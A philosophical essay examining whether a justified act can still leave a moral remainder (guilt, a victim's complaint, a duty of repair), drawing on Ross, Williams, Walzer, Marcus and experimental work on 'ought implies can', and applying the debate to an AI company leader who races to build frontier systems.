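# Can a Justified Act Still Be Wrong? The Consistency Objection to Moral Remainder and the AI Leader Who Races

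## What the objection says and why it matters for AI leaders

Some people who run AI companies believe that the systems they build could cause a catastrophe, and they build them anyway. They argue that if careful developers stood aside, less careful ones would build the same systems first. On this reasoning, they impose a risk on people who never agreed to it, but abstaining would leave those people worse off. Racing here means building frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) quickly, at a risk to others, to keep a rival the builder thinks more dangerous from leading.

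The choice has an older form in moral philosophy. The paper *Moral Purity and the Lesser Evil* describes the decision whether to do a lesser evil oneself to prevent someone else from doing a greater one. Nobody would face this decision if everyone were conscientious. The AI leader faces it because of what she expects her rivals to do.

Whether she is right about them is a matter of fact and forecasting. If she is mistaken and racing is not the least-bad option, she has done wrong in the ordinary way and the consistency objection does not apply. The objection concerns the case where she is right. It holds that an act cannot be both justified and wrong, so the agent owes nothing for a justified act. Its opponents believe that a justified act can leave a moral remainder, such as fitting guilt, a victim's complaint, or a duty to apologise or repair.

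A leader could use either view to excuse her conduct. De Wijze (2022), in *Are 'Dirty Hands' Possible?*, defends the idea of justified wrongdoing but concedes that people who mistakenly accept it will use it to excuse evil acts as necessary and honourable. A leader who accepts the objection and convinces herself that racing is the least-bad option can also conclude that she owes nothing to the people she endangers.

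### The two steps

The objection combines two claims:

1. A justified act is not wrong.
2. Where an agent has done nothing wrong, she owes nothing for what she did.

Together, the claims entail that an agent who acts with justification owes nothing for what she did. So anyone who thinks the leader owes something for having raced must reject at least one of them.

In de Wijze's reconstruction, the critics argue for step 1 as follows. Many reasons contribute to a decision, and any of them can outweigh others. A moral verdict comes after the weighing, so no further reason remains that could outweigh it. Calling an act right reports that verdict, so calling it wrong as well would report a second, opposite verdict, and there can be only one. The legal philosopher John Gardner, who did not hold this view himself, called it the closure view, the view that no act is wrong unless it is wrong all things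 considered.

The objection nevertheless has a wide following. Nick and de Wijze (2023), in *50 Years of Dirty Hands*, describe the charge of incoherence as the most persistent criticism of justified wrongdoing. They find it among both consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, and deontologists, who judge them by duties and rules. A leader can therefore invoke it without being a utilitarian.

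Step 2 needs its own defence, because deciding that an act is justified doesn't settle what the agent should do afterwards. A critic of dirty hands can accept that a justified act is never wrong and still think that the agent has something to make up for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* uses W. D. Ross's example of someone who breaks a fairly trivial promise to help a person in need. She did no wrong, but she should in some way make it up to the person she let down. The entry also uses Simon Blackburn's case of a coach who rightly picks Agnes for the team over Belinda. The coach will still talk to Belinda, encourage her and give her tips for improving.

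The promise is a harder case for step 2 than the coach's conversation with Belinda. Belinda had no claim to a place, and a coach who walked past her would be unkind but would owe her nothing, so a defender of step 2 can say that the coach spoke to her out of decency. The person who received the promise had a claim to have it kept, and it is natural to think that whatever she gets afterwards is a substitute for that rather than a gift.

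Other opponents of the objection reject step 1. In *Dirty Hands Defended*, Eggert (2023) argues that an act can be permissible all things considered and still involve wronging someone. If so, step 2 does not apply to the leader, since it covers only agents who have done nothing wrong. Rejecting step 1 shows that the leader's justification does not settle whether she owes anything, but it does not by itself show what she owes or how much.

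### Terms

A doctor has promised to meet a friend for dinner. On the way she comes upon a car crash and stops to treat the injured, leaving her friend waiting at the restaurant. All things considered, meaning once every reason has been weighed, she ought to have stopped. Her promise gave her a pro tanto duty, a duty with real weight that other duties can outweigh. Both sides agree that her duty to the injured outweighed her duty to her friend, but they disagree about what is left of a duty once it has been outweighed.

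Some philosophers don't call a conflict a moral dilemma if one duty wins. In a moral dilemma, an agent is required to do each of two things and cannot do both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dilemmas adds that neither requirement overrides the other. By that standard, the doctor does not face a genuine dilemma, and neither does an AI leader for whom racing is the least-bad option. De Wijze uses "conflict" and "dilemma" interchangeably, so he can speak of dilemmas even where it is clear what to do. The difference matters because an argument that genuine dilemmas, in the narrower sense, are impossible would not by itself show that the doctor's friend has no complaint.

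People can answer an accusation with a justification or an excuse. Someone who justifies an act claims that it was right, as a driver might if she sped because her passenger was bleeding to death. Someone who excuses an act admits that it was not right but denies or reduces the blame, as a driver might if he sped because his speedometer had failed. Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*, takes this distinction from J. L. Austin and observes that people who break a moral rule for good reasons often offer both at once. An AI leader who says "Someone else would have built it" could also mean either. She might mean that competition left her no real choice, which is an excuse. The leader who matters here means that the world is safer with her in the race, which is a justification.

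To wrong someone is to breach a duty owed to that particular person, who then has a complaint. A person can be harmed without being wronged. The waiter who loses a tip when the doctor fails to appear is also worse off, but she did not wrong him because she had promised him nothing. Defenders of the consistency objection say she did not wrong her friend either, because her duty to meet him ceased to apply at the roadside. Opponents say she breached that duty and had an excellent reason to do so.

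The idea of dirty hands is that an act can be right on balance and still wrong someone. Walzer, who popularized the phrase in philosophy, asked how it can be wrong to do what is right. Most philosophers who followed him write about politicians, but Eggert notes that such cases can arise in any area of life. A mother who reads her son's private diary because she fears he will kill himself may be doing what she should, but someone who believes in dirty hands can add that she has wronged him.

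How paradoxical this sounds depends on the meaning of "wrong". According to *The Problem of Dirty Hands* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the believer in dirty hands claims that the whole act, in its context, is both wrong and not wrong. This is stronger than saying that the act is right in some respects and wrong in others, and it looks like a contradiction. Eggert makes the more modest claim that the act is not wrong all things considered but contains a pro tanto wrong, which the agent ought to address afterwards. This is consistent, though a critic can ask what the word "wrong" adds. If a pro tanto wrong is only a reason against the act, and stronger reasons outweigh it, perhaps nothing of moral interest remains. Eggert needs it to be more than an outweighed reason, and her answer is that the victim's right survives.

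### Three things called a remainder

Writers on the subject use "remainder" to mean a feeling, a complaint or a duty. One can be present without another, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

Feelings are the least decisive consideration. According to the entry on moral dilemmas, a person who feels guilt thinks she has done something wrong, while a person who feels regret need not. In the entry's example, an army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg with too little anaesthetic will intensely regret the pain she causes, but she has no reason to think she did wrong. Both sides would accept that the AI leader may feel this kind of regret, but insisting that she should feel guilt assumes that she has done wrong, which is the point at issue. People can also feel guilt when they are not at fault. In another of the entry's cases, a man driving safely and within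 the speed limit kills a boy whose sled slides under his car, and he feels something best described as remorse. Among defenders of dirty hands, De Wijze treats such experiences as evidence that justified wrongdoing is real, while Eggert warns that our emotions may be mistaken.

A complaint belongs to the victim and does not depend on what the agent feels. De Wijze holds that victims of dirty-handed acts can legitimately complain that someone has treated them immorally. Eggert explains how a victim might still have a complaint when the act was justified, using the case of a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless a bystander turns it towards one. She grants that turning it is permissible. But the justification comes entirely from the five who live and has nothing to do with the right of the one who dies. He has neither waived nor forfeited that right, so in her view he still has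 it when the trolley hits him. A defender of the consistency objection will reply that his right never covered this case, because a right not to be killed does not forbid justified killings. Eggert answers that this makes rights a result of deciding what people may do, when people should take rights into account in making that decision.

A duty to repair requires actions such as paying, restoring or apologising, and it need not rest on guilt. Walzer mentions a 1968 article in which Robert Nozick suggested that breaking a moral rule for good reasons may leave a "duty to make reparations". Nozick did not call this guilt, though Walzer thought the two ideas closely connected. If the duty can exist without guilt, a leader might owe money or help to people she has not wronged.

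If a justified act is never wrong, as step 1 of the objection claims, then guilt does not fit it, and nobody can complain of having been wronged by it. There could still be a duty to repair, but step 2 rules that out too. Neither step rules out regret. A critic can therefore consistently tell the leader that she should deeply regret racing and that she owes nobody compensation for it.

### An invented example

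The following case and its numbers are hypothetical. If an AI leader abstains from racing, her rivals create a 10% chance of catastrophe. If she races, the total chance is 8%, with 5 percentage points coming from her own systems and 3 from her rivals'.

| | From her systems | From rivals' systems | Total chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| She abstains | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| She races | 5% | 3% | 8% |

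Racing lowers the total risk by 2 points, which improves everyone's chances, but it also makes her the source of 5 points of risk, where before she was the source of none. Much of the disagreement is about which of these effects she has to answer for. If a catastrophe follows, there is a five in eight chance that her own systems caused it. The figures don't show whether a rival would have caused one anyway in those cases, so some of the people who died might have lived had she stayed out.

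Racing also leads to one smaller harm, and this one is certain. To keep pace, she runs a hurried test that damages a hospital's records. Suppose she could not have raced without running it. If she could have, the damage would be ordinary carelessness, and she would owe compensation whether or not any theory of moral remainders is true. Suppose too that no third option, such as racing a little more slowly, would have been better than both of hers.

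The hospital's patients benefit from the 2-point fall in risk like everyone else, but they have also suffered a loss that others have not. Their claim is easier to assess because the harm has already happened, the victims can be identified, and someone can estimate the cost of restoring the records. The risk of catastrophe falls on everybody and may never turn into harm. If it does, there may be nobody left to compensate. According to the consistency objection, if racing was justified, the leader wronged neither the patients nor the public and owes them nothing, though she may pay for the records out of generosity. Many people will find that easier to accept about the risk than about the records.

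The leader also differs from the torturers and liars of the dirty hands literature because she does not intend to harm anyone. The encyclopedia entry on dirty hands reports Jennifer Rubenstein's view that aid agencies do not have dirty hands when armed groups exploit their food and medicine, partly because the agencies do not intentionally do harm. Rubenstein calls their hands "spattered" instead. The racing leader falls between the aid worker and the torturer. She intends no catastrophe, but 5 points of the risk come from systems she built herself. Someone who thinks that she wrongs the public must therefore show that exposing people to a risk can wrong them even when doing so lowers their overall danger.

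In *There is No Dilemma of Dirty Hands* (2007), Kai Nielsen denies that a justified act leaves a moral remainder, and so do most consequentialists. Bernard Williams and Michael Stocker think it can. Christopher Gowans accepts part of the critics' logic but still defends the idea of unavoidable wrongdoing.

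## 1930 to 1978: Ross, Williams and Walzer on wrongs left behind by right acts

Philosophers discussed what remains of an outweighed duty long before they wrote about dirty hands. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) used the example of a broken promise to work out what happens to a duty when a stronger one outweighs it.

### Ross on outweighed duties

Ross argued against two simpler theories. Kant held that certain duties, such as keeping promises, never give way to the duty to relieve distress. G. E. Moore held that the only duty is to produce as much good as possible, so a promise matters only for the good that keeping it would do. Neither theory allows that a promise can count in its own right and still be outweighed by something more important.

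Ross tested Moore's theory with a numerical example. Suppose an agent can keep a promise to A, which would produce 1,000 units of good for him, or break it and produce 1,001 units for B, to whom she has promised nothing, with all other consequences equal. Under Moore's theory, she should break the promise, but Ross thought that only a much larger difference would justify that. If he is right, A has a claim on her that is separate from the good he stands to gain.

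Ross called the duty behind such a claim a prima facie duty, now usually called a pro tanto duty. An act can have one feature that counts in its favour, such as relieving distress, and another that counts against it, such as breaking a promise. Whether the agent should do it depends on all its features together. Ross compared this to the way gravity gives a body a tendency to move in one direction, while its path depends on all the forces acting on it.

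Ross thought that someone who breaks a promise in order to help a person in distress never stops recognising a duty to keep it, just as a weaker force goes on pulling when a stronger one prevails. She feels compunction, though not shame or repentance, and recognises a further duty to "make up somehow" to the promisee.

This is enough to reject step 2 of the consistency objection, because the promise-breaker has done nothing wrong but still owes something, though it leaves step 1, that a justified act is not wrong, in place. Ross said that a prima facie duty is, strictly speaking, not a duty but something that tends to be one. And if the promise-breaker has no reason for shame or repentance, it is hard to see how she could have wronged anyone.

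Ross was also unclear about where the duty to make up for the broken promise comes from. In his list of prima facie duties, he bases reparation on a previous wrongful act. Breaking the promise was right, so it can't create a duty of that kind. A few pages later, he bases reparation on "the infliction of injuries on others". A person can injure someone without acting wrongly, unless Ross meant "injury" in its old legal sense of a wrong.

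The difference matters most where nobody has promised anything, as with the hospital patients whose records the AI leader damaged by running a hurried test. If only wrongful acts call for reparation, and racing was justified, she has no duty to make reparation to the patients. If injuries call for it, she has that duty whether or not she wronged them.

A defender of the objection could also accept the promise case but try to limit what it shows. Perhaps anyone who makes a promise also implicitly promises to make amends if she cannot keep it. Making amends would then be part of keeping her word. Step 2 could still hold for harms between strangers, who have made each other no promises.

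### Williams on beliefs, desires and moral claims

Ross reported that an outweighed duty survives, but he said little about why. Williams offers an explanation in his 1965 essay "Ethical Consistency", reprinted in *Problems of the Self*. The essay compares moral conflicts with conflicts between beliefs and between desires.

For Williams, two beliefs conflict when each could be true but some fact prevents them from both being true. His example is a man who believes that a certain politician became a minister in October 1964 and that the same politician was a Conservative. Logic allows both beliefs to be true, but no minister who took office then was a Conservative, and once the man learns this he can't consistently keep both.

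Desires often conflict in a similar way. A thirsty, lazy man wants a drink and wants to stay in his chair, but the drinks are elsewhere. If someone brought him one, he could satisfy both desires. The obstacle is usually a fact about the world, as it is with the beliefs about the minister, though Williams allowed that some conflicts of desire are different.

Discovering the conflict tends to weaken a belief but not a desire. To believe something is to believe that it is true, so a person who finds that two of her beliefs cannot both be true is already starting to give one up. The thirsty man's desire for a drink does not weaken just because he also wants to stay seated.

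Beliefs and desires also differ in what happens after a person decides between conflicting ones. Someone who decides that a belief is false no longer holds it, except in odd cases where she says she can't help believing it. But a desire can outlast the decision to reject it. The man who stays in his chair may go on wanting a drink, or start wanting something like it. If there is no substitute, he may regret what he missed.

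Williams argued that moral conflicts resemble conflicts of desire in two respects. A person who cannot do both of the things she ought to do need not conclude that one of the duties was an illusion, and after she acts on one, the other can persist as regret. To avoid contradiction, he gave up agglomeration, the principle that someone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both.

Williams's example is Agamemnon, the Greek commander whose fleet could not sail for Troy until he sacrificed his daughter Iphigenia. As commander, he ought to further the expedition. As a father, he ought not to kill his daughter. These duties do not contradict each other, and with a fair wind he could have fulfilled both. Williams thought that if the arguments for the expedition convinced Agamemnon and he killed her, it would be glib to call him irrational for being unable to sleep afterwards. He may be sure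 that he chose correctly and still lie awake because he knows he killed his daughter.

The comparison undermines one argument for the consistency objection. According to that argument, only one of two conflicting duties can win, so the other must have been a mistake, and nobody can wrong a person by neglecting a duty that never existed. This wrongly treats the losing duty as if it were a false belief. If the doctor who promised to meet a friend for dinner discovers that the dinner is next week, she was mistaken about having to go tonight and has nothing to regret. But when she stops to treat people injured in a car crash, she was not mistaken about her duty to her friend, who is still waiting because of the promise she made.

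But the comparison only suggests that she wrongs her friend. Rejected desires also persist, yet the thirsty man who regrets his drink has wronged nobody. A duty might likewise stay in the agent's mind after it has stopped binding her. Fives (2024) makes the related objection that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a defeated reason.

Williams apologised for using the idea of regret less clearly than he would have liked, but not for bringing emotions into the discussion, because he thought that what a person feels has a good deal to do with whether he is admirable. A defender of the objection can agree. She can think better of Agamemnon for his sleepless nights than of a father who slept soundly after the same act, and still deny that they are evidence of a wrong.

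Williams also connected moral conflict with moral realism, roughly the view that there are moral facts for people's judgements to get right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams*, he argued in "Consistency and Realism" that rationality requires people to see conflicts between beliefs, but not ethical conflicts, as ones that can ultimately be eliminated. On the entry's reading, this implies that ethical claims are less apt to be true or false than factual ones, but not that they can't be true or false at all.

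Moral remainders do not depend on that conclusion. Ross thought the principles of prima facie duty were as self-evident as mathematical axioms, and that any particular prima facie duty was an objective fact about the situation. He still held that the duty to keep a promise survives when a stronger duty outweighs it. A realist can say it is a fact both that the doctor's promise gave her friend a claim and that the injured had a stronger one.

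### Walzer on guilt and penance

Walzer made a stronger claim than Ross. Ross did not think that someone who rightly breaks a promise need feel shame or repentance, but Walzer thought that someone who rightly overrides a moral rule can be guilty. His 1973 article responded to a dispute about the rules of war. Thomas Nagel had suggested that a person who must choose between upholding an important moral principle and averting a disaster might do wrong either way. Richard Brandt had replied that this could not happen, because the right guidelines and calculations would always show either which choice was right or that it did not matter which the person made.

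In one of Walzer's two political cases, a candidate can win an important election only by making a deal with a dishonest ward boss, a local politician who can deliver votes. In return, the candidate must grant contracts for school construction over the next four years. He might hesitate because the deal is dishonest, because some of his supporters trust him to refuse such deals, or because he doubts his own motives. Walzer thinks the rest of us should hope he overcomes these scruples and makes the deal, and that we want him in particular to make it because he has scruples.

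In the other case, a politician wins office on a promise to end a colonial war and travels to the colonial capital to negotiate. Terrorists have hidden bombs in the city's apartment buildings and set them to explode within 24 hours. A captured rebel leader knows, or probably knows, where they are. The politician believes that torture is always wrong and said so often during his campaign, but he orders his officials to torture the prisoner.

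Walzer says that an act like this may be exactly right in utilitarian terms and still leave the person who does it "guilty of a moral wrong". He contrasts the politician with a soldier in Augustine's writings who is sad about killing in a just war. Augustine did not think such a soldier did wrong, so sadness was an adequate response. Walzer thinks that ordering torture was a moral crime, so he expects more than sadness from the politician.

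A critic can use the phrase "in utilitarian terms" to deny that there is a paradox. If the act is right by a utilitarian standard and wrong by another, the two standards disagree, and someone has to choose between them. But Walzer does choose, since he hopes that the candidate will make the deal and says that we would not want to be governed by people who consistently refused to do such things. He therefore has to show that an act can still be wrong after we have decided that the agent should do it.

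Walzer's main evidence comes from how people defend themselves when they break moral rules. A utilitarian can treat the rules as guidelines that sum up what has worked in the past. Someone who breaks one for good reasons, after careful thought, could then be proud of herself. Walzer replies that people rarely feel proud in such cases. Hamlet, for example, mixes an excuse with his justification when he speaks harshly to his mother and says he must be cruel to be kind. He hopes kindness will result but does not deny that he is being cruel. Walzer concludes that a rule still stands after someone has overridden it.

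But people's habits of speech could be confused, so a utilitarian may try to explain them without accepting that anyone is guilty. Hare suggested that feeling guilty is useful because it makes people slower to break good rules. Walzer answers that a person who accepts this explanation will tend to stop feeling guilty, since he no longer believes he has done wrong. If he still feels guilty, the utilitarian is encouraging an innocent man to suffer.

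This is a good reason to doubt that useful guilt would last among people who understood the theory, but it does not show that their guilt was ever accurate. A false belief can be useful while people hold it, and may stop being useful once they learn it is false.

Walzer tries to separate guilt from guilty feelings with the example of a firing squad. Some of the rifles contain blanks, so no member of the squad knows whether he is an executioner. If the execution is not wrong, the trick spares innocent men needless distress. But a man might believe that the prisoner is innocent and still join the squad for some overriding moral or political reason. Walzer says that if this man's belief is morally serious, he will know that he is guilty, and the blanks will not comfort him.

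The example illustrates the difference between feeling guilty and being guilty, but it assumes that a justified act can still be wrong, which the consistency objection denies. Walzer asks the reader to share the man's belief about the prisoner and to allow that he may have good reasons for taking part. Anyone who accepts the objection will say that if those reasons justify taking part, then taking part is not wrong, however guilty he feels.

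Walzer considers three earlier writers' answers to what the politician should do if he is guilty, including Machiavelli's and Max Weber's. Machiavelli taught that good men must learn to do bad things and offered them power and glory if they succeeded, but he did not say how they should feel. Weber imagined a politician who knowingly gives up his soul and suffers for it. Walzer distrusts this answer because the politician decides for himself how much he should suffer for his crime, and nobody else can tell whether he has suffered that much.

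Walzer prefers the answer in Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, whose Russian terrorists kill for their cause and accept execution for it. He thinks the play exaggerates a sensible doctrine that a particular crime calls for a particular penalty, and that a person who has undergone the penalty has clean hands again. One of his footnotes gives a milder example. In the fourth century, Basil of Caesarea distinguished killing in war from murder, but suggested that soldiers who had killed might abstain from communion for three years.

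Walzer admits that nobody except a priest has the authority to impose such penalties on politicians. C. A. J. Coady, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dirty hands, doubts that anyone should impose them. If the politician did what was necessary and somehow right, it is hard to see why he deserves blame or punishment. It also seems unfair for citizens who wanted him to act as he did to punish only him.

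Those objections apply to punishment more than to repair. Someone can restore a hospital's records without accepting blame for damaging them. Walzer says little about repair beyond his brief mention of Nozick. Penance is something the politician undergoes, and it need not help the man his officials tortured.

Walzer rejects the view, which he finds in Maurice Merleau-Ponty's *Humanism and Terror*, that a good outcome can absolve a person of the harm she did, though victims who see a happy result may forgive her. He adds that outcomes have many causes and may depend heavily on luck. On his view, an AI leader who races would still have something to answer for even if no catastrophe followed. A safe decade would not show that her racing had made it safe, and it would not restore the patients' records.

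Walzer later narrowed the circumstances in which he thought dirty hands were permissible. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he defended the bombing of German cities early in the Second World War as a response to a "supreme emergency". By 2004 he held that dirty hands were permissible only when the "ongoingness of the community" was at stake. His 1973 cases do not meet that standard because, as Coady points out, neither involves a threat to the survival of a whole community. One concerns an election, and the other a bombing campaign that might kill hundreds of people but leave the community intact.

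This change affects when a leader may dirty her hands, but not the claim that she is guilty when she does. An AI leader trying to prevent a global catastrophe comes closer to meeting the later standard than the candidate does, but Walzer's argument may still not cover her. He says the purpose of political leaders is to protect the community, and the head of a company has no such office. In 1973 he had already distinguished politicians, who claim to act on everyone's behalf, from other entrepreneurs, who merely cater to people's interests.

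### Williams on victims and reluctant politicians

Williams returned to these problems in "Politics and Moral Character" (1978). According to Coady, he distinguished morally criminal acts, which he discussed under the heading of "violence", from merely disagreeable ones, which he thought politicians often have to do. The disagreeable acts include making misleading statements, breaking promises, forming temporary coalitions with distasteful people and, for someone in a sufficiently important position, coercion up to blackmail.

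Williams argued that even when a politician has chosen rightly, the victims may have a justified complaint. Such a complaint gives the agent a reason for regret that does not depend on his already feeling it, since Iphigenia's complaint would be just as good if Agamemnon felt no regret. This could supply the step that Fives finds missing.

It is hard to say what justifies the complaint, since a defender of the consistency objection will say that the victim has only suffered a loss. Williams needs the victim to still have a claim despite the politician's reasons for acting, as Ross thought the promisee did. The fact that victims complain does not show that they have such a claim, since people sometimes complain without justification.

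Williams also argued that politicians who are reluctant to do disagreeable things even when necessary are more likely to refrain from them when they are unnecessary. An AI leader who runs the damaging test without qualms, because racing requires it, may run the next one just as readily when there is time to do it properly. This claim about character is plausible, but it is a prediction and could be false of particular people.

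If it is true, voters and boards have a reason to choose reluctant leaders. A consequentialist can accept that reason without believing in justified wrongs, but she has to hope that the reluctance will survive in leaders who regard it only as a useful habit. Walzer's argument about useful guilt gives her some reason to doubt that it will.

Coady replies that many of the acts Williams lists are not wrong in every circumstance. Lying to a murderer to protect an innocent person is acceptable. Blackmailing a vicious criminal to free his victim may also be permissible, and need not even be regrettable. Other acts are regrettable without being wrong, such as punishing a child by withdrawing privileges. Remorse is more closely connected with wrongdoing than regret is, but people can confuse it with sorrow or discomfort about something they had to do. Coady concludes that such feelings are at best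 an inconclusive test for dirty hands.

This is a good reply to anyone who infers a wrong from a feeling. It is less effective against the claim about complaints, because in most of these examples nobody seems to have a complaint. The murderer was not entitled to help in finding his victim, and the criminal was not entitled to keep his. A fairly punished child may be unhappy without having been wronged. But the patients whose records the AI leader damaged did nothing to lose their claim against her.

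Another of Coady's examples is harder for Williams. Officials may sometimes detain a person whom they reasonably suspect of carrying a contagious disease, even if he has no idea that he might be ill and has done nothing to forfeit his freedom. Coady does not think the officials act wrongly, and most people would agree. But if the man turns out to be healthy and has lost a month's wages, it is natural to think the officials owe him the money. Someone who agrees with Williams can say they owe it because they wronged him, but someone who accepts step 1 can say that nobody wronged him and that he deserves the money because he lost the wages for everyone else's safety.

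## 1972 to 1984: arguments that moral requirements cannot conflict

Coady tested dirty hands case by case, as with the man held in quarantine. A general proof that duties cannot conflict would be quicker. If two duties can never both bind a person who can fulfil only one of them, then the doctor who stopped at the car crash had no duty to meet her friend and wronged nobody by failing to arrive. Many moral theorists had assumed that duties cannot conflict, but McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, observed that they had hardly ever argued for it. Ross, for instance, wrote in 1939 that it would "put an end to all ethical judgment" if the same act could be both required and forbidden, but he did not explain how.

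Philosophers who denied that moral dilemmas exist had a partly practical motive. People consult a moral theory to find out what to do, and a theory that requires two incompatible acts doesn't help them decide. But an unhelpful theory can still be true, so these philosophers looked for a contradiction.

### The proof

Suppose Mia promises Tom a lift to the airport at noon on Saturday. She has also promised Sara to be with her in hospital for an operation, and the hospital then moves the operation to the same time. Mia can keep either promise but not both.

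Williams gave the argument informally in 1965, and McConnell later put it into symbols. Let A stand for driving Tom and B for being with Sara. OA means that Mia ought to do A, and CA means that she can. & means "and", ¬ means "not", and → means "if … then". The argument applies to Mia as follows.

| Line | In symbols | In words | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OA | Mia ought to drive Tom | She promised |
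| 2 | OB | Mia ought to be with Sara | She promised |
| 3 | ¬C(A & B) | Mia cannot do both | The times clash |
| 4 | (OA & OB) → O(A & B) | If she ought to do each, she ought to do both | Agglomeration |
| 5 | O(A & B) → C(A & B) | If she ought to do both, she can do both | "Ought implies can" |
| 6 | O(A & B) | She ought to do both | Lines 1, 2 and 4 |
| 7 | ¬O(A & B) | It is not the case that she ought to do both | Lines 3 and 5 |

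Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other, so at least one of the first five lines is false. (Line 7 only denies that Mia ought to do both, although de Wijze words it as a claim that she ought not to.) Line 3 is a fact about Saturday, so avoiding the contradiction requires rejecting agglomeration, rejecting "ought implies can", or denying that lines 1 and 2 are both true, as McConnell does.

Williams rejected agglomeration, pointing out that words similar to "ought" do not follow the rule. A man may want to marry Susan and want to marry Joan without wanting to marry both, and two courses of action may each be advisable when doing both is not. McConnell instead compares "ought" with "necessarily". If A is necessary and B is necessary, then A and B together are necessary, and obligation looks like a kind of moral necessity. Williams's examples show that agglomeration does not hold for every word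 that recommends something, but they do not settle whether "ought" is more like the words in his examples or more like "necessarily".

Rejecting agglomeration altogether also seems too strong. If Mia ought to bring Sara's glasses and ought to bring her phone, it would be strange to deny that she ought to bring both. Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, defends Williams's description of moral conflict but finds his blanket rejection of the rule too crude, and makes agglomeration conditional on "ought implies can". This restriction lets Mia's duties combine when she can fulfil them together, but not on Saturday, when she cannot. A critic will ask whether there is any reason for the restriction apart from the wish to keep dilemmas. Without such a reason, the two sides have reached a standoff, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out in an entry that McConnell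 also wrote.

There is also a second proof, which doesn't use agglomeration at all. It needs two other principles:

- **Deontic consistency:** OA → ¬O¬A. If Mia ought to do something, it is not the case that she ought not to do it.
- **Inheritance:** □(A → B) → (OA → OB), where □ means "as a matter of physical necessity". If doing one thing necessarily involves another, and Mia ought to do the first, she ought to do the second.

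Mia cannot do both, so being with Sara necessarily means not driving Tom (□(B → ¬A)). She ought to be with Sara, so by inheritance she ought not to drive Tom (O¬A). But she ought to drive Tom, so by consistency it is not the case that she ought not to drive him (¬O¬A).

The encyclopedia entry calls this the better proof, because few people doubt its first principle, deontic consistency. Even E. J. Lemmon, who believed in dilemmas, thought that a logic of obligation without it would contain only truisms and paradoxes. Inheritance is more doubtful. The doctor can treat crash victims only if there are crash victims, so if she ought to treat them, the principle seems to imply that people ought to have been hurt. This problem, called the Good Samaritan paradox, is a reason to restrict the principle, perhaps to things the agent herself does. But leaving Tom at home is something Mia does, so that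 restriction would avoid the paradox without blocking the proof. Anyone who insists on lines 1 and 2 needs a better reason to reject inheritance, and Williams's argument about agglomeration is not one.

### Marcus on consistent rules

Ruth Barcan Marcus, a logician who believed that moral dilemmas exist, argued in 1980 that they do not make a moral code inconsistent. She called a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which people could obey all of them in every circumstance that arises there. Her example was a two-player card game with the rules that black cards beat red ones and high cards beat low ones. When one player turns up a black two and the other a red ace, the rules give different winners. But some shuffles would produce a whole game without any such pair, so the rules are consistent. Likewise, "keep your promises" is a consistent rule, even though Mia can't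 follow it on Saturday.

This definition answers the charge that the rules contradict each other, but it doesn't identify a false line in either proof, because the proofs start from the rules together with the fact that Mia can't be in two places at once. The definition is also little help to a person in a conflict. The encyclopedia entry's example is a defence lawyer who must keep her client's secrets and also tell the court if the client commits perjury. She could do both in a world without perjury, but that doesn't help her with a client who has just lied under oath.

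Marcus also concluded that if moral conflicts are real, people have a further duty to arrange their lives and institutions so that fewer arise. Mia, for example, might have asked Tom whether he had another way to get to the airport. An AI leader who thinks that racing breaches a duty to the public would have to look for agreements with rivals, or for laws, that would make racing unnecessary. Someone who denies that duties conflict can recommend the same steps because they make a catastrophe less likely, but not because they would spare the leader from wronging anyone.

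Marcus's advice about institutions has some force even for people who reject dilemmas, because the proofs apply to one person at a time. Suppose that each of two leaders ought to protect her own country by getting ahead of the other. They cannot both succeed, but no contradiction follows, because neither has to do both things. Some opponents of dilemmas accept conflicts of this kind, on the ground that nobody chooses the combined act of two people. Everyone in a dangerous race could therefore be doing what they ought to do.

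### Does "ought" imply "can"?

Lemmon and Roger Trigg responded differently to the first proof, treating dilemmas as counterexamples to "ought implies can". Philosophers have often regarded that principle as common sense. In *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment*, Buckwalter and Turri (2015) ran eight online experiments to test whether ordinary people accept it.

In the first experiment, 80 participants in the United States read about Walter, who promises to pick up Brown at the airport but can't go because of either a serious car accident or clinical depression. Participants chose one of four statements, which combined "obligated" or "not obligated" with "able" or "not able". In the accident version 80% chose "obligated" but "not physically able", and in the depression version 88% made the corresponding choice. Random answers would have produced 25%.

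The fourth experiment more closely resembles a moral dilemma. Jessica, a lifeguard, sees two swimmers drowning too far apart for her to rescue both, and she rescues one. Of 41 participants, 93% said she had a duty to rescue both but was unable to. Participants assigned her little blame, with an average rating of 1.83 on a scale from 1 to 7. In the last experiment, 85% of participants asked about Walter's obligation after the accident said he still had one, while 97% of those asked about blame said he was not blameworthy. Buckwalter and Turri conclude that common sense rejects "ought implies can" but may accept "blame implies can".

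They also checked whether participants were simply ascribing obligations to everyone. In another story, a man whose legs are suddenly paralysed sees a girl drowning. When asked about morality, 78% said he was obligated to save her but unable to. When asked about the law, 74% said he was unable to save her and had no obligation.

Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017), in *Does ought imply can?*, suspected that the wording of the answers had produced these results. "Obligated, but not able" follows the order of the story, in which Walter first makes a promise and then has an accident. Participants might choose it as the best summary of events without thinking that the obligation outlasted the accident. So they gave 123 people the accident story with differently worded answers. With the original wording, 88% chose "obligated, but not able". When the answers mentioned the inability first, only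 47.5% said that Walter was obligated. When the choice was between "obligated, even if he is not able" and "not obligated, because he is not able", 5% did.

In a second study, they asked people what they had meant. Of 31 participants who had chosen "obligated, but not able" and agreed that Walter was unable to go, 23 said they did not mean that he was still obligated after the accident. With clearer questions, 126 out of 127 people said that Walter had no obligation, and 79% of 42 people said that Jessica was not obligated to rescue both swimmers. Kurthy and colleagues used a similar story with and without the phrase "because he is not able", which might push people towards an answer. Without the phrase, 84% denied the obligation, compared with 88% when it was included.

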